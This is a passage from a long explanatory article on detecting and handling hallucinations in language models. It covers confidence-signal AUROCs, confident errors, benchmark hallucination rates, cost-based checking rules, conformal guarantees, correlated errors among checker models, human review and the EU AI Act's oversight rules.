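| No check | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 390 | 200 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 210 | 200 | 8% |
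| 0.95 | over 712 | 50 | under 38 | 200 | under 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of the answers a user sees is still wrong. Reducing this to one in twenty would take a threshold of about 0.985, and out of 1,000 questions the system would show only about 20 correct answers and one wrong answer. These counts depend on the extreme ends of two invented curves, so they are not a forecast for any real model, but they show how many correct answers can be lost in removing the last errors.

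The main results depend less on the shape of the curves. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the losses would be 52%, 27% and 7% at the same three AUROCs. Only the claim that the loss falls below 5% at an AUROC of 0.95 depends on the choice of curves.

At an AUROC of 0.71, a check that removes four-fifths of the errors also removes 52% of the correct answers, regardless of how many answers were wrong before the check. It therefore removes far more correct answers when the model is usually right than when it is usually wrong.

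| Errors per 1,000 questions before the check | Errors removed | Correct answers lost | Correct answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 600 | 130 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 200 | 390 | 2 |
| 50 | 40 | 494 | 12 |

GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA, from tests by Kalai and colleagues, are a real example close to the first row. Compared with when it was told never to abstain, the model gave 58 fewer correct answers and 559 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions, which is an excellent trade-off. A more accurate model with the same discrimination would lose many more correct answers for each error it avoided.

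### How good are real signals?

Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Their examples are an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on claims in biographies. They say an AUROC of 0.95 is far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

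Some newer results are higher. The multiple-choice method of Cao and colleagues reached 0.92 to 0.94 on trivia, and Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence reached 0.959 in the test by Meyer and colleagues. But Claude made only eight errors in that test. Trivia questions also tend to concern well-known facts, whereas Yona and colleagues are mainly interested in rare ones, such as which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. On the more specialised questions that Pawar and colleagues put to GPT-5.4, the best methods reached 0.67 to 0.81. The cluster therefore still describes difficult factual questions fairly well, but no longer all factual questions.

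### Errors that the model repeats

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer gives signals based on doubt nothing to detect.

Suppose that 50 of the 250 wrong answers above and 300 of the 750 correct ones come out the same way every time. All 350 receive the highest possible agreement score. A supervisor that relies on agreement has to show all of them or none, so even at the strictest threshold that lets any answers through, one in seven of the answers shown is wrong.

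*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had the correct knowledge and measured how certain they were of their answers. It found that models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they have the correct knowledge. These confident errors appeared consistently across models and question sets, and existing methods of reducing hallucinations had limited success against them.

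*HACK* (Simhi et al., 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model's parameters contain the required information and by how certain the model is. The table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | It gives a different birthday each time | It names the same former prime minister each time |
| The model has the fact | It names Monroe in some replies and Jefferson in others | It gives the same wrong name each time, although another wording of the question brings out the right one |

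Repeating the question can expose errors that the model makes with low certainty. To correct the outdated prime minister, the model needs a newer source. If the model already has the fact but doesn't use it in its answer, teaching it the fact again may not help. Yona and colleagues call all confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can reduce them. The findings of Simhi and colleagues suggest that some of these errors could be reduced in other ways, and that more knowledge may help less with them than Yona and colleagues claim.

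Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can catch some of the errors the model makes consistently. The probes of Zhou, Medina and Chawla did this for common misconceptions. However, such classifiers can't catch errors that look the same inside the network as a correct answer.

### Why a hallucination rate depends on its denominator

Benchmarks for factual knowledge record whether a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or gave no answer. A "hallucination rate" may divide the wrong answers by all questions, by the answers given, or by the questions the model did not get right. Two hypothetical models with the same number of errors show how much the choice of denominator can change the rate.

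| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong | 90 | 90 |
| Declined | 10 | 810 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 9% | 47% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 10% |

Someone reading an answer needs to know what share of the answers given are wrong, and by this measure model A is far safer. The last row measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give a correct one, and by that measure model B looks much better. This is a reasonable test of whether a model admits ignorance, but it ignores how many correct answers the model withholds.

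The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last definition for its benchmark AA-Omniscience, and counts partial answers along with refusals in the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Refusals don't change the net score, so a guess raises it on average when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

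### Where the leading models stand

The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and omits questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. The table compares it with two predecessors that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on the earlier version. The company published the accuracies, Fable 5.2's net score, and the hallucination rates of the two older models. The other figures are calculated from these.

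| | Claude Fable 5 (earlier version) | Claude Fable 5.1 (earlier version) | Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% | 79% |
| Wrong | 22.0% | 23.8% | about 12% |
| Partial or no answer | 12.6% | 9.0% | about 9% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong among non-correct) | 63.6% | 72.6% | about 57% |
| Net score | 43 | 43 | 67 |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. Of the 9% of questions without a full answer, it declined 6.6% outright. Fable 5.2 did much better on both correct and wrong answers, even though most models score lower on the new version of the test. It still gave wrong answers more often than it declined.

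These results fit the view that progress has come mainly from models answering more questions correctly. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. Anthropic was ahead because its models had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI held their positions because of their models' accuracy. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Claude Fable 5 seven points ahead of the previous leader, mainly because of higher accuracy.

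The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of refusing, its rate would rise from 57% to 60% without any new errors. Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the complement of the hallucination rate. Based on the rounded rates, the extra correct answer would slightly lower the model's score.

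On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate is impressive only if accuracy is also high.

The published rankings put an upper limit on Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can then be no higher than about 65%, at least 13 points below that of Fable 5.2. It answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. Carbon therefore makes far fewer errors and gives fewer correct answers, as one would expect from a trade-off.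 But the two models also differ in knowledge, so measuring the trade-off itself would require testing the same model twice, once free to abstain and once told to guess.

SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised set of 1,000 short factual questions, shows how much developers differ on when a model should decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI runs the test independently. In its *SimpleQA Verified* results, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as "a guessing game" with no penalty for errors. Across the models it tested again, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI's scores now measure how much a model can recall when it has to guess, and no longer measure whether it declines when it should.

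Google's own score for the benchmark, called F1, does take refusals into account. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy among the answers given, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + answers given)

A model that answers every question and gets half right has an F1 of 0.50, while one that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right has an F1 of 0.53, even though it answers only 40% of all questions correctly. But F1 still rewards guesses that are probably wrong. An extra answer raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, so a model at 0.50 gains from any guess with a better than 25% chance of being right.

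Yona and colleagues plotted results for leading models on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The more reliable ones often declined to answer and gave fewer correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. The plot predates the Gemini 4 and Claude Fable models.

### Expressing doubt instead of declining

Instead of discarding so many correct answers to meet a threshold, a model could show all its answers and say which ones it doubts. Yona and colleagues propose this as "faithful uncertainty", which means that the doubt expressed in a response should match the model's own doubt. They measure this much as Liu and colleagues did when testing prompts, from the average gap between the decisiveness of a response's claims and the model's confidence in them. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim from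 its wording alone, and confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. After averaging over all levels of confidence, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

They mainly argue that faithfulness is achievable even if a model can't perfectly separate correct answers from errors. Output is faithful if it matches the model's own state, which is in principle fully available to the model. Eliminating errors is harder because the output has to match the world, and some of the world is missing from the training text. A model that would give the same answer 60% of the time only has to detect that rate and word the answer to reflect it, whether or not the answer is true.

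They also argue that faithfulness avoids the loss of correct answers. Suppose 60% of the answers given a confidence of 0.6 are right. A system that has to eliminate errors must withhold all of these answers, while a faithful system shows them with a hedge. Doctors similarly distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

In the simulation, a faithful model would show all 1,000 answers. If it hedged the answers below the threshold and stated the rest firmly, an AUROC of 0.71 would give the following result.

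| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated firmly | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| Hedged | 390 | 200 | 66% |

No correct answer is lost. But two in three hedged answers are right, so a reader who ignores them loses as many correct answers as if the system had abstained, and a reader who believes them all accepts 250 errors. The benefit depends on someone treating hedged and unhedged answers differently. For example, someone who checked the 590 hedged answers first would find 200 of the 250 errors.

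### Might the truth be readable inside the model?

The conjecture about discrimination would be wrong if networks reliably represented which statements are true and researchers had not yet learned how to extract that information. There is some evidence for such a representation. Orgad and colleagues found information about truthfulness in networks that gave wrong answers, and Simhi and colleagues found that models can make confident errors even when they have the right knowledge. Training may also lead networks to represent truth, because true statements help to predict other text.

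Yona and colleagues reply that the search is worthwhile but depends on models representing truth in the same way across the whole range of rare facts. They doubt that models do, because probes often fail on new kinds of questions and published AUROCs remain well below 0.95. They also interpret OpenAI's work on confessions as showing that models can learn to admit intentional violations but not hallucinations. Confidence signals, by contrast, are already accessible. They note that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, even though several studies found that reasoning models hallucinate more.

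The debate is unsettled, because low scores for today's probes don't prove that better ones are impossible, and success on one set of questions doesn't show that a probe detects truth in general. The answer probably differs between kinds of error. If the right fact is stored in the network, a better probe might find it. If the fact is absent, a probe can at best detect that it is missing, which is enough to justify abstaining. If the world changed after the training text ended, the network may contain neither the new fact nor any sign that it is missing.

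### Would users accept the hedges?

People may prefer decisive answers, and a model that keeps hedging can seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative writing, and that a hedge can cover just a small part of a long answer. The model might mark one date or line of code as doubtful and state the rest plainly.

This addresses the annoyance but not the incentive to sound confident. If the people who rate replies during training reward confidence, training will tend to remove the hedges again, and Yona and colleagues list the overconfidence caused by post-training as an open problem. They offer no experiment on what users prefer. Liu and colleagues provide some support, since human judges preferred the answers from their more elaborate prompts 83% of the time, but judges comparing answers in a study may not have the same preferences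 as customers choosing a product.

### Is a hedged error still an error?

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. Under this definition, hedging reduces hallucinations from 250 to 50 in the example above without correcting any answers. Someone who copies an incorrect date into a contract still has the wrong date, even if the model hedged it. A benchmark that adopted this definition would also have to guard against models that avoid hallucinations by hedging every answer.

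Yona and colleagues do not answer this objection. They describe a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. They accept that uniform hedging is useless, so they require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that answer. This is a good reason to count hedged errors separately from confident ones, but not to stop counting them.

A faithful hedge also means something different from what a reader is likely to understand. A hedge is faithful when its decisiveness, the probability a reader gives to the claim being true, matches the model's confidence, which is how consistently the model repeats the claim. The two can match perfectly even when the claim is false. A model that consistently repeats an error can therefore faithfully say "I am confident", which means only that it would probably give the same answer again.

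## How does a supervising system act on a doubtful answer?

A confidence score helps remove errors only if a software rule, a second model or a person acts on it. The rules, software and people that decide what happens to an answer make up a supervisory framework. This framework can release the answer, flag it, look it up, pass it on for checking or withhold it.

### Following one answer

Suppose a buyer asks a company's assistant about a possible supplier. The model replies, "Halden Coatings was founded in 1987, employs 240 people, holds a fire-safety certificate valid until 2028 and has never been sued." The supplier and the numbers below are fictional.

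The software splits the reply into four claims and scores each one, in this case by the share of ten repeated answers that agree with it. A raw score of 0.9 does not yet mean a 90% chance of being right, so the operator converts it using earlier claims that people have marked true or false. If 88% of the earlier claims with a raw score of 0.9 were true, the new claim gets a probability of 0.88. The expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do.

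| Claim | Raw score | Probability of being true | Harm if false | Expected harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1987 | 1.0 | 0.97 | $10 | $0.30 | Release |
| Employs 240 people | 0.9 | 0.88 | $10 | $1.20 | Release with a flag |
| Certificate valid until 2028 | 0.9 | 0.88 | $1,000 | $120 | Look up in the issuer's register |
| Never been sued | 0.7 | 0.60 | $1,000 | $400 | Withhold and send to a lawyer |

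The claims about the headcount and the certificate are equally likely to be right, but an error about the certificate would do a hundred times as much harm. The software can settle the certificate claim with a quick search of a register. Confirming that there were no past lawsuits takes more work, so a lawyer has to do it.

A second model can help the system choose what to do. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, an overview from an assurance company, describes using larger models to check smaller ones. If uncertainty is high for the small model and low for the large one, the small model probably lacks the necessary information, and the system can use the large model's answer. If uncertainty is high for both, the question may be ambiguous. DNV's example is a user who asks what to do about a pig stuck in a pipe. In the oil industry, a "pig"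 is a device for inspecting pipelines, so the best action may be to ask whether the user means the device or the animal.

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that collects 8 to 32 numbers per answer, including token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, how far retrieved documents support or contradict the claims, and the results of tools such as calculators. A small statistical model, trained on marked answers, combines these numbers into one probability. If the probability is just below the threshold for answering and the documents support few of the claims, the system searches once more. If it still declines to answer, it gives the reason, such as contradictory evidence.

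### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct. Releasing it unchecked has an expected harm of (1 − p) × harm of an error. If a check catches every error, it replaces this with the cost of checking. A check is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p) × harm of an error > cost of checking,

which is the same as

p < 1 − cost of checking / harm of an error.

If an error does $1,000 of harm and a check costs $20, an answer needs a check when its chance of being right is below 1 − 20/1,000, or 0.98. At 97%, for example, the expected harm is $30, which is more than the check costs. If an error did only $100 of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.80.

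Real checks miss some errors. If a check misses 20% of them, checking costs $20 plus a fifth of the expected harm. The system can also withhold the answer, which might cost the user, say, $100 in lost time.

| Probability of being correct | Release | Check | Withhold | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $10 | $22 | $100 | Release |
| 0.90 | $100 | $40 | $100 | Check |
| 0.50 | $500 | $120 | $100 | Withhold |

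With these numbers, the system should release answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.975, withhold those below 0.6 and check the rest. Oehri and colleagues use a simpler version with no checking option. If withholding an answer is a tenth as bad as giving a wrong one, their system answers only when the probability of being correct is above 0.9.

For some questions, an error could do so much harm that the system shouldn't rely on the model's confidence at all. *SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues) applies this idea to a chatbot about HIV, which estimates the risk of each question. If the risk is above a set level, the chatbot bypasses the generated answer, however confident the model is, and uses a rule-based component with verified answers. At lower risk, it accepts generated answers if the model's confidence and past accuracy are high enough. It also has a list of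 questions it should never answer.

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If answers scored at 0.98 are right 90% of the time, the expected harm of each is $100, five times the cost of a check. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an operator who wants to stop reviewing a certain kind of task first needs about 3/q audits without a single error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. In the example, q is 20/1,000, or 2%, which requires about 150 clean audits. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of 150 clean audits would be about 5%.

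### Cutoffs with a guarantee

Conformal methods use held-out cases to choose a cutoff that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková (2024), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI*, used one to turn GPT-4o's diagnoses of skin diseases into sets of possible diagnoses. To make a set that contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, the basic procedure is:

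1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in building the system. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each question, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. In general, with n questions and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
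4. For a new question, keep every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives four diseases probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it contains all four.

The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the cutoff. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model will return larger sets.

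Kim and colleagues used 366 cases of six skin diseases and gave GPT-4o only the 12 features that a patient could report. Its first choice was right 51% of the time, compared with 85% for a conventional statistical model trained on such cases. The researchers also grouped similar cases and chose a separate cutoff for each group, so that the sets of possible diseases could be smaller where GPT-4o did well. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (2025), the sets for psoriasis, a common condition, contained 1.77 diseases on average. The sets for the rare pityriasis rubra pilaris contained all six, so they did not narrow the diagnosis.

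The guarantee holds on average across the cases in a group, not for each disease separately. If 5% of the patients in a group have a rare disease, the sets could omit it every time and still meet the 90% target. The sets would never include the right diagnosis for a patient with a seventh disease, because the system can only choose among the six.

For long answers, a conformal method can delete doubtful claims instead of listing alternatives. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on systems that receive a reference text with each question. For each held-out question, the software finds the lowest score cutoff that leaves only true claims. It then picks a cutoff high enough for 90% of these questions, with the same small correction as above. In a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff and joins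 the rest.

This guarantees that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claim. An empty answer meets this condition, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers with little or no useful content. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that favours high-confidence text during generation instead of deleting claims afterwards. The method produced more useful answers at the same target, especially where claims depended on one another.

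### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption by choosing the cutoff on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from a small Qwen model. The share of answers without a false claim then fell below the target in some tests, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the held-out set brought the share back to the target, but many more answers were then empty.

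Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. The models ran in a compressed form at a temperature of 0.5, and their answer sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. With a cutoff chosen under the same settings, 90.2% of the sets did. With cutoffs chosen at other temperatures or levels of compression, an average of 63.9% did, and only 50.8% in the worst case.

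A low temperature makes probabilities more extreme, so a right answer that the model doesn't rank first may get almost no probability and be left out of the answer set. The effect varied between models and question sets, and sometimes the answer sets contained the right answer more often than required. An operator who expects the temperature or other settings to vary can compute a cutoff for each setting and use the most cautious one, but this makes the answer sets larger.

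Oehri and colleagues nevertheless say that their guarantee still holds when the questions change, although they also list such changes as a limitation. They report error rates of 4.8–5.3% among the answers given, for a target of 5%. Their paper is weak evidence for the claim, because it gives most results only as ranges and most of the authors' e-mail addresses are placeholders. The printed formula for the cutoff is also the wrong way round, so with a permitted rate of 5% it would let through about 95% of the errors in the held-out set.

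### Four kinds of supervisor

An answer that fails the threshold needs someone or something to check it. The four usual checkers differ in what they can add and which errors they tend to miss.

| Supervisor | What it adds | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Another attempt with the same knowledge | Errors the model makes every time |
| A different model | Knowledge from different training | Errors that both models make |
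| Retrieved sources | Evidence that the model may lack | Errors in the source, or a misreading of it |
| A human expert | Judgement and the ability to investigate | Errors outside the expert's field, or overlooked through fatigue |

Models are poor at finding errors in their own work, partly because the work is their own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models. The models left an average of 64.5% of their own errors in place after checking their work, but caught the same errors when these appeared to come from someone else.

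Starting a new conversation might therefore help, but the evidence is weak. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the same model scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

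One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original one. The study has some gaps in its records, and Song excluded one set of reviews because they may not have been raw model output.

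Retrieved sources can correct an error that all the models share. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a method that looks for the least confident stretch of an answer. It found an unsupported claim in one response but gave no useful signal for a cooking procedure that the model had invented and stated confidently. Only outside evidence could have exposed that procedure as invented. Good sources can also make up for a model's small size. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model given the right Wikipedia page described lesser-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did.

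### Why shared errors matter

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently of each other, the share that gets past both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second checker adds nothing and 20% still get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

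errors that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

With two miss rates of 20%, this is 4% + ρ × 16%.

To measure how strongly checkers' mistakes correlate, the researchers had 15 open models judge the same claims and also trained classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, this would mean that both miss about 10% of errors when they come from the same family and about 8% when they don't, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Two checkers from the same family that each missed only 15% would both miss about 7%, less than the more varied pair, so finding better checkers can help more than finding more varied ones.

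The measured results also show that mixing families made little difference. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, while pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% with one type of classifier and 8.4% with the other.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In some cases, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this test could prove at least 11% false. The test can't detect an error if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are then consistent.

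Asking several models doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

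*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but a second model may miss a larger share of them. An operator can reduce the problem by giving less weight to models that tend to err together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that, in tests with three judges, this weighting was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

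### Calling a second model only when needed

A second model can be expensive. If it has ten times as many parameters as the first, it adds about ten times the computation. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Verify when Uncertain*, reduce this cost by calling it only for some questions:

1. The first model answers the question ten times, and the software measures how much the answers disagree.
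2. If they disagree very little, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree a lot, it treats the answer as a hallucination.
3. If the disagreement is in between, a second model also answers ten times. The system accepts the original answer only if the two models' answers agree well enough.

The researchers first tested whether a second model was needed. They trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from the agreement among one model's answers. It did only slightly better than the best existing methods, so there was little left to gain from repeated answers alone.

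The experiments covered 20 pairs of open models on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10. The system had to call the second model for 72–87% of the questions, depending on the set, to keep 95% of this gain, and for 40–49% to keep 70% of it. An operator who wants nearly all the benefit therefore avoids only a modest share of the calls. Even a weaker second model could help, but calling it for every question was worse than calling it for some.

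If the first model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the system accepts it without checking it with the second model. Xue and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they say that very consistent answers are likely but not certain to be right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was informative even among the most consistent answers, so some errors that the second model could catch never reach it. An operator could also send the second model a random sample of the consistent answers, or all those where an error would be especially harmful.

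### Deciding when to search

An agent that can search the web or a database faces a similar choice. Let s be the probability that its answer will be right after a search. By the same reasoning as before, a search is worthwhile when

(s − p) × harm of an error > cost of searching.

Suppose an agent's own answer has probability p of being correct, and its answer after a search has probability s. If s is 0.95, an error costs $1,000 and a search costs $20, the agent should search when p is below 0.93. If the available sources are poor and s is only 0.70, it should search when p is below 0.68, so an agent that is 90% sure should keep its own answer. Searching for everything can therefore add errors as well as cost if the agent tends to believe whatever it finds.

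A model can be highly confident of an outdated fact, so confidence alone is not enough to decide when to search. For questions about officeholders, prices or laws, it is safer to search every time.

Confidence also becomes less informative after a search. When Zhou, Medina and Chawla gave models misleading passages, the models adopted the false claims without becoming less certain. A supervisor that scores only the final answer would release many such errors. It could instead save the answer the model gave before the search and compare it with the final one. If they differ, either the model or the source is wrong, and another source can help decide which. That source must be independent, because ten websites that copied a date from one another provide no more evidence than one.

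Oehri and colleagues found that raising the number of retrieved passages from three to eight increased the share of questions their system answered by about one percentage point, at the same error rate. Adding passages beyond eight brought no further gains and sometimes made the results worse by introducing contradictions.

### Sending only the doubtful passages to a person

People are usually the most expensive supervisors, so it makes sense to show them the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Precision Auditing*, Sarkar compared three ways of reviewing 1,000 answers about company earnings reports. In the focused method, a person reviewed an answer only if five answers to the same question differed too much in meaning or if the cited document didn't support the claim.

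| Method | Answers reviewed | Hallucinations caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100% | 96.4% | $625 |
| Review a random sample | 10% | 9.8% | $62.50 |
| Review doubtful answers | 16.8% | 91.2% | $105 |

About 64% of the answers that the focused method selected contained an error, which implies roughly 118 errors in total. Reviewing the other 832 answers would have caught about six more for another $520, or around $85 each. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile if an error costs more than $85, as a wrong figure in a financial report easily might. Whether the focused method is the best compromise, as Sarkar presents it, therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

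Reviewers also seemed to tire less when they reviewed just the doubtful answers. They found 4% fewer errors in the fourth hour of a session than in the first, compared with 28% fewer when they reviewed everything. Highlighting the relevant sentence in the source cut the average time per answer from 45 to 27 seconds.

These figures need a good deal of caution. Sarkar, who works for the IT company Wipro, calls the study simulated and does not make clear how much of the reviewing the five experts did. The costs assume that checking an answer takes 45 seconds with every method, although doubtful answers probably take longer. The focused method would do worse with a model that repeats its errors, unless the check against the documents caught them.

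User studies provide better evidence that guidance saves time. *U-Lens* (2026) describes an interface that directs people to the uncertain sentences in a long answer and helps them plan how to check them. Participants, who could check five sentences, took an average of 22.3 minutes for the whole task with this interface and 28.8 minutes with confidence cues alone. In *HoT* (2025), people judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions in nearly 25% less time when the supporting facts were highlighted.

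### What the law and standards ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, so the Act does not generally require a person to check every answer.

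High-risk uses include some systems in healthcare, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Aydin and colleagues note that most other chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act as passed in 2024 set the start date of the high-risk rules at 2 August 2026 for most of these uses, and at 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

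NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is voluntary. It suggests that organisations compare a system's output with known correct answers, using automated tests and human oversight, and recommends verifying sources and citations before release and during use. Neither the profile nor Article 14 sets a maximum rate of invented answers or a confidence level below which someone must check an answer, so each organisation has to choose its own thresholds.

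## What can a user who does not know the subject do with a warning?

A company can pass a doubtful answer to a lawyer or a second model, but someone using a chatbot at home usually gets only the warning. An invented example illustrates that person's options. A chatbot writes a long answer about an illness the user knows nothing about. The answer makes 100 factual claims, and 15 of them are false. Software highlights 26 claims as doubtful, of which 9 are false. So 35% of the highlighted claims are false, compared with 8% of the other 74.

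| What happens to the 26 flagged claims | True claims kept | False claims kept | False among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader keeps them all | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| The reader discards them all | 68 | 6 | 8% |
| An expert removes the false ones | 85 | 6 | 7% |

An expert can go through the 26 claims and pick out the 9 errors. A reader who doesn't know the subject has to keep them all, discard them all or find help. Discarding them all can be dangerous, because one of the 17 true claims might be a warning not to combine two medicines.

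The flags do help a user who can ask someone else to check claims. Someone who checks the 26 flagged claims will find 9 errors, whereas 26 claims picked at random would contain about 4. To find the other 6 errors, they would have to check all 74 unflagged claims, about 12 for each error.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Without flags, readers have to judge an answer by its wording, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the US and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

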